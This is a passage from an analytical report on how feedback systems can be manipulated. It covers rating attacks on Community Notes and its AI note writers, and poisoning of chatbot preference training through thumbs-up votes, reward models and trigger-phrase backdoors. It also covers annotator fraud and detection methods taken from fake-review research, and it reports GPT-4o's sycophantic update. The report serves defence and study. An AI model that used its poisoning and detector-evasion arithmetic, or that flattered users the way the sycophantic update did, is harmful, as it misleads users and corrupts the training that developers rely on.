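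Honest raters can also undo some attacks. A note that becomes public attracts more ratings, and a poor one may lose its status when the scores are next calculated. The simulation left this out, so it makes the attack look easier than it would be. Other simplifications make the attack look harder, such as adding the best available rating one at a time instead of searching for the best combination, which might need fewer ratings.

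The estimates are also somewhat dated, because they use ratings from before February 2025. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has since late 2025 also used a second scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, to publish notes with fewer ratings. An attacker usually needs fewer accounts when there are fewer honest ratings to outweigh, so this model could be easier to manipulate, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many accounts it would take. Researchers are also working on the core formula. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), for instance, proposes giving less weight to unreliable raters.

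### Suppressing one side's notes

Truong and colleagues studied a broader attack, in which a hostile minority tries to keep helpful notes from appearing. They ran X's public code on simulated ratings, so they knew the true quality of every note. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters as they are on X.

The algorithm made many mistakes even without an attack. When every simulated rater rated every note, it left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic spread of ratings, it left 30–40% of them unpublished, even though all the raters were honest and neither side was polarised.

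The researchers then added bad raters, who behaved normally except that they marked down notes good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes.

Bad raters who targeted only the notes that leaned one way began to have an effect when they made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, they suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side and left the other side's notes almost untouched. Polarisation made the system more fragile, as did a habit of rating mostly one side's notes. Depending on the combination of the two, the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

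X has a filter that should catch such people. It removes raters unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' final status. The filter works well when there are few bad raters, but once there are enough to change the final statuses, their ratings match those statuses and the filter no longer removes them. Any warning sign that compares accounts with the majority view has this weakness, because a large enough attack changes the majority view.

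Truong and colleagues suggest a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side as another sign of manipulation. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. But the software's estimates of which way a note leans can be inaccurate, so the operator would need an independent way to sort the notes.

An attack on this scale would be expensive with fake accounts. About 1.15 million people had rated at least one note by June 2025. Five per cent of them is roughly 58,000 accounts, whose phone service would cost about $173,000 a month. An attacker might need fewer, since many of those raters are no longer active and the simulated attackers did not concentrate on particular notes. A political movement might also recruit real volunteers, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report on a pro-Conservative influence operation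 among contributors. Truong and colleagues describe testing the core formula and the filter for unreliable raters, but not X's other safeguards, so their percentages are better evidence of how the formula fails than of what would happen on X today.

### When ratings train the writer

Until 2025, a false rating on Community Notes could affect only notes that people had written. Ratings now also influence AI systems that write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), co-written by members of X's team, proposed this use of ratings and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A developer first trains one model to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. The developer then combines the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, which is the reward for training a second model to write notes. Only humans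 would rate the finished notes.

Li and colleagues warned that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, since raters do not always notice errors. They called this "helpfulness hacking". It can happen without an attacker, but manipulated ratings could make it worse by rewarding inaccurate notes.

X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. The largest is X's own Community Writer, described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) reported that by September its six accounts were responsible for 55% of helpful notes and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers submitted.

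One of the Community Writer's models is a version of xAI's Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues describe this training only briefly, saying that it uses information about what people previously found helpful. They also trained a second version of Grok to predict whether a draft will earn helpful status, and the system drops drafts that seem unlikely to. Another filter compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent helpful notes and 100 recent failures. False ratings could therefore affect what the model learns to write and which of its drafts reach the public.

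Ratings also determine how much an AI writer may publish. X calculates a hit rate from the writer's recent notes:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with a rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can write 500. Suppose a writer has 100 recent notes that count towards the rate, of which 20 are helpful and 80 undecided. If an attacker returns ten of the helpful notes to undecided, the writer's daily limit falls from 500 notes to 50. An attacker who wants to silence a productive writer may need to change only a few notes.

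The weakest point may be the rule for deleting drafts. The Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and withdraws any it predicts are unlikely to succeed. It normally waits for five ratings, but can act on three or four if the prediction is confident enough. Three or four hostile accounts might therefore be able to remove a new note by rating it before many other people saw it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the prediction takes raters' viewpoints into account, which should make a one-sided attack harder. A successful attack could still do considerable damage, because 42% of the posts that had a helpful note in June 2026 had no human-written proposal.

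In Collaborative Notes, a newer format, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then rewrite it in response. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions published between February and early May 2026, which had received 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 11 each. Factual corrections and added context were the most likely to end up in the next version, while subjective opinions about policy rarely did. This offers some protection against a group that only states its opinions, but less against one that supplies false facts.

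A shortage of ratings makes all of these systems easier to influence. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the waiting notes had fewer than ten. AI writers can produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate, so a few coordinated accounts may supply a large share of the ratings on any one note.

No one yet knows how many false ratings it would take to change what the Grok writer produces. But the effect could outlast the attack, because X locks a note's status after two weeks. A false note that stays up that long could remain in the data as an example of what people found helpful.

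## Estimating what it takes to steer a model through its training feedback

False ratings change what a chatbot tells its users only after the developer trains the model on them, a step that leaderboards don't have. Researchers have found that one or two hundred false ratings are sometimes enough to change what a small open model says. Nobody outside the companies that develop ChatGPT and Claude can repeat the measurement on those models, so estimates for commercial chatbots depend on these laboratory results and on what the developers disclose.

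### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the route in unusual detail. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

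Before a launch, OpenAI also gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Someone with many accounts might therefore influence whether the company releases a model as well as what the model learns, though they presumably can't choose which of their accounts join the test.

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. The gap between updates helps defenders, because a developer that trains in batches has weeks to look for suspicious groups of accounts before their ratings have any effect. On a leaderboard, votes can change a model's rank within days.

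Other developers' practices are harder to establish. xAI trained its note-writing version of Grok on what Community Notes raters had found helpful. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models. That confirmation does not show whether clicks from Claude's users also serve as rewards.

Human reviewers are the other source of feedback. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible answers. Cox also reports, from an internal document, that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Unlike ordinary users, contractors on a project like this don't choose the prompts. But they rate answers all day, so each account supplies far more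 ratings than that of an ordinary user, who may be one of hundreds of millions.

### What two hundred votes did

In the tests by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker had to get the model to produce a false statement before voting for it, so its prompts told the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5 produced the false one 43% of the time. Qwen and Zephyr, two open models with about seven billion parameters each, did so 47% and 68% of the time, respectively.

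The researchers did not try this on a live service. They constructed a feedback log of 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned, meaning that they came from the attacker. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then trained Zephyr on the log using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for single up or down votes, which minimises this quantity for each example:

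loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. z measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point, β controls how strongly training limits that drift, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs-up becomes more likely or one with a thumbs-down becomes less likely. The formula doesn't take into account who voted, so a developer that wants to discount a suspicious account has to do so separately.

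One test used an invented animal called a wag. When the model had to choose between a statement that the wag exists and one that it doesn't, it chose the statement that it exists 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?" The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so routine quality checks would probably miss the attack.

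The poisoning had a much weaker effect on answers to open questions. When asked what a wag is, the model went back to its original kind of answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. After training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it produced the false content in only 16% of its answers. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the two-choice figures overstate what users would see.

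Insecure code was an exception. When 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to make it contradict facts it has learned. If so, coding assistants are a more promising target for attackers than encyclopaedic facts.

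The training method mattered too. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Under DPO, the same attack had an effect of only 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls this comparable to the KTO result, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%. A developer that trains on side-by-side choices may be considerably safer from this attack than one that trains on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, but one small experiment is weak evidence for that.

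### Why the number may matter more than the share

Poisoned feedback can steer a model even when honest users provide most of the training data. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9%. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones.

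This is probably because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction on the same subject. Ratings of recipes or cover letters push it in other directions, so adding more of them does little to cancel the attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern at a much larger scale and in a different kind of training. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

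The researchers also fine-tuned finished chatbots, adding examples in which the model obeyed harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

However, Souly and colleagues let their attacker write training text, which someone clicking thumbs-up cannot do, and they did not study preference training. Their attacks also faded slowly when training continued on clean data, so the effect of an old attack might fade as a developer keeps updating its model, unless the attacker keeps voting.

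Another reason not to generalise too far from these two studies is that their honest data contained very little about the subject under attack. Clean text almost never contains the attacker's trigger phrase, and ordinary feedback contains nothing about wags. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million ratings between updates. If one in 100,000 concerns the attacker's subject, there are 100 honest ratings, enough to offset a good part of a 100-vote attack. If one in 1,000 does, there are 10,000. Attacks probably need the fewest votes on subjects that few people ask about, such as a small company or a little-used piece of software. Neither paper measured how much honest ratings on the same subject weaken an attack.

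### How many accounts a detector has to catch

If the number is what counts, a detector has to leave the attacker with too few surviving ratings, however many honest ratings surround them. Let T be the number of poisoned ratings that the attack needs and c the share that the detector removes before training. Then:

ratings the attacker must submit = T / (1 − c)

The table uses T = 100, the number in the diluted false-news test.

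| Share removed | Ratings submitted | Accounts, at 100 ratings each | Accounts, at 10 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 20 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

A detector that catches half of the poisoned ratings only doubles the number an attacker must submit. At the five cents per rating that Selvam and colleagues used for Community Notes, 200 ratings would cost only $10. The formula doesn't account for larger groups of accounts being easier to detect.

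Identity checks alone would not prevent the case in the first row, because one real person with one account can supply 100 ratings in an afternoon and would pass any check the operator chose. Such checks help only when the operator also limits how much one account can contribute on one subject.

Sampling would also raise the number of accounts needed, as it does on Community Notes. If a developer trained on a random 1% of its ratings, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 ratings to get 100 into the training data. The number of honest ratings would fall in the same proportion, but a large chatbot would still have more than enough.

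Finding the attacker's accounts is harder than on a leaderboard because they are so rare. Suppose ten million accounts rate answers and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, belong to the attacker. Even if a detector caught every sybil account, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make it flag about 10,000 honest accounts, or 100 for each sybil account. As the service grows, this ratio gets worse and the attack gets no harder. A developer would do better to look for groups of accounts that push the same unusual claim than to score every account separately.

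### Attacks on the reward model

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's choices train a reward model to predict which answers they prefer, and that model is then used to train the chatbot. The proposal for training AI note writers works in much the same way. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses people's choices on a single topic, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

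The extra step of training a reward model gives some protection. *RLHFPoison* (2023) reports that poisoning the reward model was a less effective attack because it did not directly affect the chatbot's own training. The largest model in those experiments had 13 billion parameters. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that a developer can weaken the attack by using separate data for the reward model and the chatbot. Searching for the poisoned comparisons did not work because they were too hard to tell from ordinary ones.

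A developer could estimate its own exposure by solving the attacker's problem first. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) states that problem for DPO as:

minimise ‖x‖₀ subject to ‖π(x) − π†‖₁ ≤ ε

Here x marks which comparisons the attacker reverses, and ‖x‖₀ counts them. The model trained on the altered data is π(x), the model the attacker wants is π†, and ε is how far apart the two may be. The solution is the smallest number of reversed comparisons that brings π(x) within ε of π†. An attacker who can only click would usually need more than this minimum, since the formula allows any comparisons in the data set to be reversed. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies related questions in theory, for both DPO and training with a reward model.

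Detection has improved since 2024, at least in simulation. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that leaves a comparison unchanged if it matches the model's ranking and corrects it if it strongly conflicts with that ranking. When only clear-cut comparisons had been reversed, the method flagged 95% of the reversed comparisons and 0.8% of the clean ones, and 91% of the comparisons it flagged had been reversed.

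That last figure depends on the base rate. The three percentages imply that roughly 8% of the comparisons were reversed. If only one in 1,000 had been reversed, the same detector would have been right about only one flag in nine. The method looks for disagreement with the model, so it should struggle where the model has low confidence, as with an obscure company. An expert who corrects the model's mistake would also look like an attacker. Because of these problems, a flag justifies a closer look at the accounts involved but doesn't prove an attack.

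### Fraud among paid annotators

Paid annotators give their names, and often proof of identity, before they start. Fraud is still well documented, and most of it is committed by people who want wages and don't care what the model learns.

The worst reported episode took place on a project that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents describing contributors who submitted gibberish, wrong information and text from chatbots. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one team and said there were no background checks. Some spammers who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale reportedly responded in part by excluding workers from whole countries, including Egypt,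 Kenya and Pakistan. The company called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers.

Document checks have since become standard at Outlier, a platform that Scale runs, but even a genuine identity document doesn't establish who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade on Facebook and WhatsApp in accounts that have already passed verification. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so workers elsewhere buy or rent accounts there, and a renter might give the owner half the earnings.

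Accounts sell for modest prices, although many sellers are swindlers. One asked an undercover reporter for $70, then another $30, then $50 more, and never handed over the account. Another trader said he obtained ten accounts a day. A man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out how it had spotted them.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it also monitors behaviour in real time and investigates flagged accounts. This combines a universal check on entry with something close to anomaly-triggered verification. By 2026 the checks had become more intrusive. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) found that Outlier's policies allow it to collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and on some projects to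 capture the worker's screen about once a minute. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

Repeated face checks make it harder to hand an account to someone else, but they have drawn privacy complaints. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four countries over the biometric checks and online tracking at Outlier, which has more than 900,000 workers (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Scale rejects the allegations and says the monitoring is partly meant to prevent fraud. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

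Mercor, another supplier, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One recruit went through a video interview with an AI system and a background check, and had monitoring software installed, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Workers accept these heavy demands because they need the money, but a volunteer who has just clicked thumbs-down would not accept them.

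Checks of this kind establish who is working, but not whether the person is trying. Cox reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating. The instructions for reviewers forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. They tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and to keep their reasons from the person under suspicion. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Their judgements can be wrong, and a mistake can cost a contractor income. Scale's leaked files included the names of contractors who had been "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

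A careless annotator who picks answers at random makes the data noisier, while a hostile one pushes the model in a particular direction. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, though they doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. By the arithmetic above, it could make a difference if the sabotage were concentrated on one subject. An annotator who rated a prompt every ten minutes would produce 200 ratings in about 33 hours, but an annotator who cannot choose the prompts would rarely see the same subject twice.

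Annotators who write examples have more power than those who only vote on the model's answers. On the Mercor recruit's first project, several hundred people wrote questions and ideal answers. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, instead of getting the model to produce them, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. A single dishonest writer might therefore do more damage than many dishonest voters, which is a reason to apply the strictest identity checks and reviews to writers. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but that few people have studied how feasible this would be.

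### When the ratings are honest

The best-known case of user feedback damaging a commercial chatbot involved no known attack. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

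An OpenAI update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It did not measure how much of the damage came from the clicks alone. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

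Checking every voter's identity would have changed nothing, because the people clicking were presumably real and meant what they clicked. The trial before launch did not help either, because it relied on the same kind of evidence, and users in the trial liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users had responded well. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

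OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behavioural problems could in future block a release. Tests of the finished model can also catch the effects of false ratings, whoever cast them, but only on subjects the testers think to examine. For example, a test for sycophancy would not reveal that the model had started to treat wags as real.

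## Choosing the signs of suspicious activity: evidence from fake reviews and recommender attacks

Tests of the finished model can miss an attack, so an operator also has to look for the accounts behind it. The available signs fall into four kinds.

| Kind of sign | What it catches | Honest behaviour that resembles it | Whether AI feedback systems record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and device | Many new accounts on one device or network | A household, office or university sharing a connection | Yes where people log in, less so for anonymous visitors |
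| Timing | Sudden bursts of votes, or one account voting very fast | A class assignment, a model launch, a news event | Yes, since any server can log the time of a vote |
| Ratings that deviate from others' | Accounts that keep favouring one target against the general view | Expertise, minority tastes, use in another language | Yes, but most people cast too few votes to compare |
| Links between accounts | Accounts that repeatedly rate the same things | Friends, colleagues and fans with shared interests | Yes on Community Notes; on Arena and in chatbots, two people rarely rate the same answer |

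Most of the evidence about these signs comes from review sites and recommender systems, which have dealt with paid manipulation for more than 20 years.

### What Yelp's filter catches

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, hides reviews that its software flags as unreliable but lets readers open the hidden list, so outsiders can compare hidden and visible reviews. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that the filter had hidden roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. They used these as a proxy for fraud and concluded that chain restaurants, and restaurants with little competition, are less likely to have fake reviews. Such restaurants probably have less to gain from fake reviews, since a chain's reputation, for example, depends less on its Yelp page. The result is therefore some evidence that the filter catches real fraud.

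Yelp keeps its method for filtering suspected fake reviews secret. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried to work out which signs the filter uses by training classifiers to predict its decisions. They collected about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered 14% of the reviews. On equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, a classifier that used words and word pairs was right at most 67.8% of the time, while one that used the reviewers' habits was right 86% of the time.

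Reviewers with at least one filtered review differed from other reviewers in five habits. In the filtered group, 75% had posted six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three. About 80% of the filtered group gave ratings that differed from other people's ratings of the same businesses by at least 2.5 stars on average. They also wrote shorter reviews, gave more positive ratings and repeated themselves more. Leaving out any one habit lowered the score by only two to six percentage points, so the result did not depend on a single sign.

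Honest people have some of these habits too. A tourist may review a week's restaurants on the flight home, and someone with coeliac disease may give one star to a bakery everyone else loves. A combination of signs is better evidence than one sign, but it still isn't proof, because the same honest person may do both of these things.

The weak result for text surprised the researchers, because an earlier detector was almost 90% accurate using words alone. That detector had learned from 400 fake hotel reviews that online workers wrote for a dollar each. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on those fakes and tested it on Yelp's reviews, it was right only 52–54% of the time. People with a real stake in a business apparently write more convincing fakes than people paid a dollar. A detector for AI feedback is likely to have the same problem, because nearly all the attackers in the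 published studies are simulated.

Language models have since made convincing text easy to produce. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, found that people could distinguish real product reviews from AI-written ones 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and that language models did no better. An operator should therefore give little weight to whether a comment sounds human. Most AI feedback is a click without any text, but the prompts behind the clicks can still be useful, because near-identical prompts link the accounts that sent them, however natural each prompt sounds.

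### Scoring one filter against another

The 86% in the Yelp study measures how often a classifier agreed with Yelp, so it does not account for fake reviews that both missed. To count those, researchers need ground truth, meaning reviews they know to be fake or genuine, but people who write fake reviews have a strong reason not to identify them.

Mukherjee and colleagues left out signs that the filter itself could have produced, such as a low number of "useful" votes, which a hidden review may get because few people see it. But if Yelp's software relies on bursts of reviews, a classifier that uses bursts will score well whether or not bursts are a good sign of fraud.

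Many later detectors have the same weakness. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) used three collections of Yelp reviews, the largest containing 608,598 reviews, and took all its labels from Yelp's filter. It counted anyone with at least one filtered review as a spammer, so 24% of the users in the largest collection were classified as spammers. *NetSpam* (2017), which also tested its detector on Yelp data, calls these labels "near ground-truth".

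Yelp also changes its decisions about which reviews to recommend. Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022), in *Reviews in motion*, collected reviews of the same businesses repeatedly and found that 8.69% had moved between "recommended" and "not recommended" over eight years, and 0.54% over four months. Some reviews moved as many as five times in 11 months, so the changes cannot all have been corrections. Changes were more common in sparsely populated areas and in lower-middle-income areas. A review that Yelp rejects isn't necessarily fake, since Yelp may also reject reviews that the business solicited or that aren't useful.

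The mix of examples in a test can also make a detector look better than it is. Mukherjee and colleagues reported an F1 score of only about 32% on the natural mix of Yelp reviews, compared with about 70% for text on the balanced data. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017) used a detector with an AUC of 0.96 on balanced data and 0.77 on unbalanced data. Changing the proportions alone should not affect AUC, so the balanced test probably contained easier cases.

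Anomaly-triggered verification could produce better labels than these, because every check adds information about an account. If the operator checks only flagged accounts, though, it learns about its false alarms and nothing about the sybil accounts it missed. Checking a small random sample of unflagged accounts would help fill that gap. The labels would still be imperfect, since an honest person may ignore the request and an attacker may buy an account that has already passed.

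### Watching sellers buy reviews

A few researchers have come closer to ground truth by watching sellers buy fake reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

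The assistants identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting. After recruitment began, these products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. After recruitment stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests many of the products were poor.

Account signs should work poorly here, because the reviewers are real customers with real purchases, and the sellers wanted people who had reviewed before. Amazon still caught some of the fake reviews. It eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for similar products that the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and most recruitment campaigns lasted less than a month. Such a delay might be acceptable for a developer that retrains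 its chatbot every ten weeks, but not for a leaderboard.

In a follow-up study, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) tested which signs would have identified the sellers. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. An ordinary product draws its reviewers from millions of customers, so it shares few with any other product. Sellers who recruit in the same Facebook groups draw on the same small pool of reviewers, so their products form tight clusters.

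The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient. To calculate it for a product, the researchers found all the other products that shared a reviewer with it, then measured what fraction of the pairs among them also shared a reviewer with each other. They trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the remaining 20%.

| Signs used | AUC | Share of buyers caught | Share of other products wrongly flagged |
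|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Timing, ratings and other review data | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Shared reviewers were the best single set of signs, but only slightly better than timing and ratings. A stronger reason to use them is that they are hard to disguise. A seller can ask for different wording or spread the reviews over several weeks, but finding reviewers who work for nobody else is expensive. Text wrongly flagged the fewest products, so it may still have been worth including at the time.

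Sellers had bought reviews for more than a third of the products in this data. If sellers bought reviews for only 1% of a site's products, the classifier that used every sign would wrongly flag about 14 products for each one it flagged correctly. The true number might be a little lower, because sellers may have bought reviews for some of the comparison products without the assistants noticing.

The researchers also clustered 65,000 home and kitchen products, with 11 million reviews, without using any labels. Two clusters containing 3.4% of the products held about 70% of those that their classifier identified as buyers. This is encouraging for an operator that has no labels, but the clusters were checked against the classifier's results, and the classifier used many of the same signs as the clustering. The finding shows that the two methods agree, much as the Yelp studies do.

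A later study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), checked its results against recruitment that researchers had observed independently. It identified 92.2% of the known recruited reviewers from public data alone. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. The other 13 may also have come from recruited reviewers, since sellers recruit elsewhere too.

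Outsiders could try something similar on Community Notes, because X publishes its ratings, but not on the clicks used to train chatbots, which only the developer sees.

### When only customers can review

Another way around the labelling problem is to compare two sites with different rules. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. A hotel's real faults, such as thin walls, should draw complaints on both sites. If hotels get better reviews on TripAdvisor, and the gap is widest for those whose owners have most to gain from cheating, fake reviews are a likely explanation.

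The researchers argued that owners of a single independent hotel gain most from fake reviews, and companies that own several branded chain hotels gain least. As they expected, hotels next door to a competitor with a strong motive to fake reviews had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven extra fake positive reviews out of 120, and that a hotel next to one had about five more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

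TripAdvisor replied with travellers' anecdotes about personalised service and value. Good service could explain why a small hotel gets extra praise, but not why the hotel next door gets extra complaints. The two sites may attract different kinds of traveller, but it is hard to see why that difference would depend on who owns the hotel next door.

Requiring a purchase is a check on every reviewer, and it makes each fake review cost money. But sellers on Amazon can get around it by refunding the purchase. Overgoor and colleagues estimate that nearly one in five of the five-star reviews in a large collection of Amazon reviews up to 2023 belonged to a pattern of coordinated recruitment. For reviews with a verified purchase, the figure was about one in eight.

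The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a paid subscription. A developer could give more weight to clicks from paying customers, or treat a free account as one mild warning sign among several. This would make a large attack more expensive, but the training data would then reflect the tastes of people who can afford the service. It would also do little against an attack that needs only one or two accounts.

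### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, are closer to AI feedback than review sites are, because they collect ratings and need no text. A shilling attack adds fake user profiles to such a system to promote or demote one item. Many recommenders predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, so a profile that rates only the target film resembles nobody and has little influence. The attacker therefore has to rate other films too, and the main types of attack differ in how the fake profiles rate them.

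| Attack | Ratings given to other items | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random ratings around the average for the whole system | One overall average |
| Average | Ratings close to each item's own average | The average for every item it rates |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few very popular items, random ratings for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top ratings for items that one audience likes, low ratings for others | What that audience likes |

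Lam and Riedl introduced the random and average attacks in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) and tested them on a large set of film ratings. The average attack had more effect because its profiles resemble more of the real users. In *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2007), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues analysed these two attacks along with the bandwagon and segment attacks. A bandwagon attack is nearly as effective as the average attack but requires only public knowledge of which films are popular. A segment attack targets the people most likely to want the item, such as horror fans for a horror film.

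A simple way to look for fake profiles is to measure how far each person's ratings are from everyone else's. The deviation measure in the Yelp study by Mukherjee and colleagues works this way:

deviation of user u = (1/n) × Σᵢ |rᵤᵢ − mᵢ|

Here n is the number of items the user has rated, rᵤᵢ is the user's rating of item i, and mᵢ is the average rating other people gave that item. In the table below, four honest people and one fake account rate three ordinary films and a target film the attacker wants to promote. The fake account's ratings follow the pattern of a random attack.

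| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Target | Deviation in a random attack | Deviation in an average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
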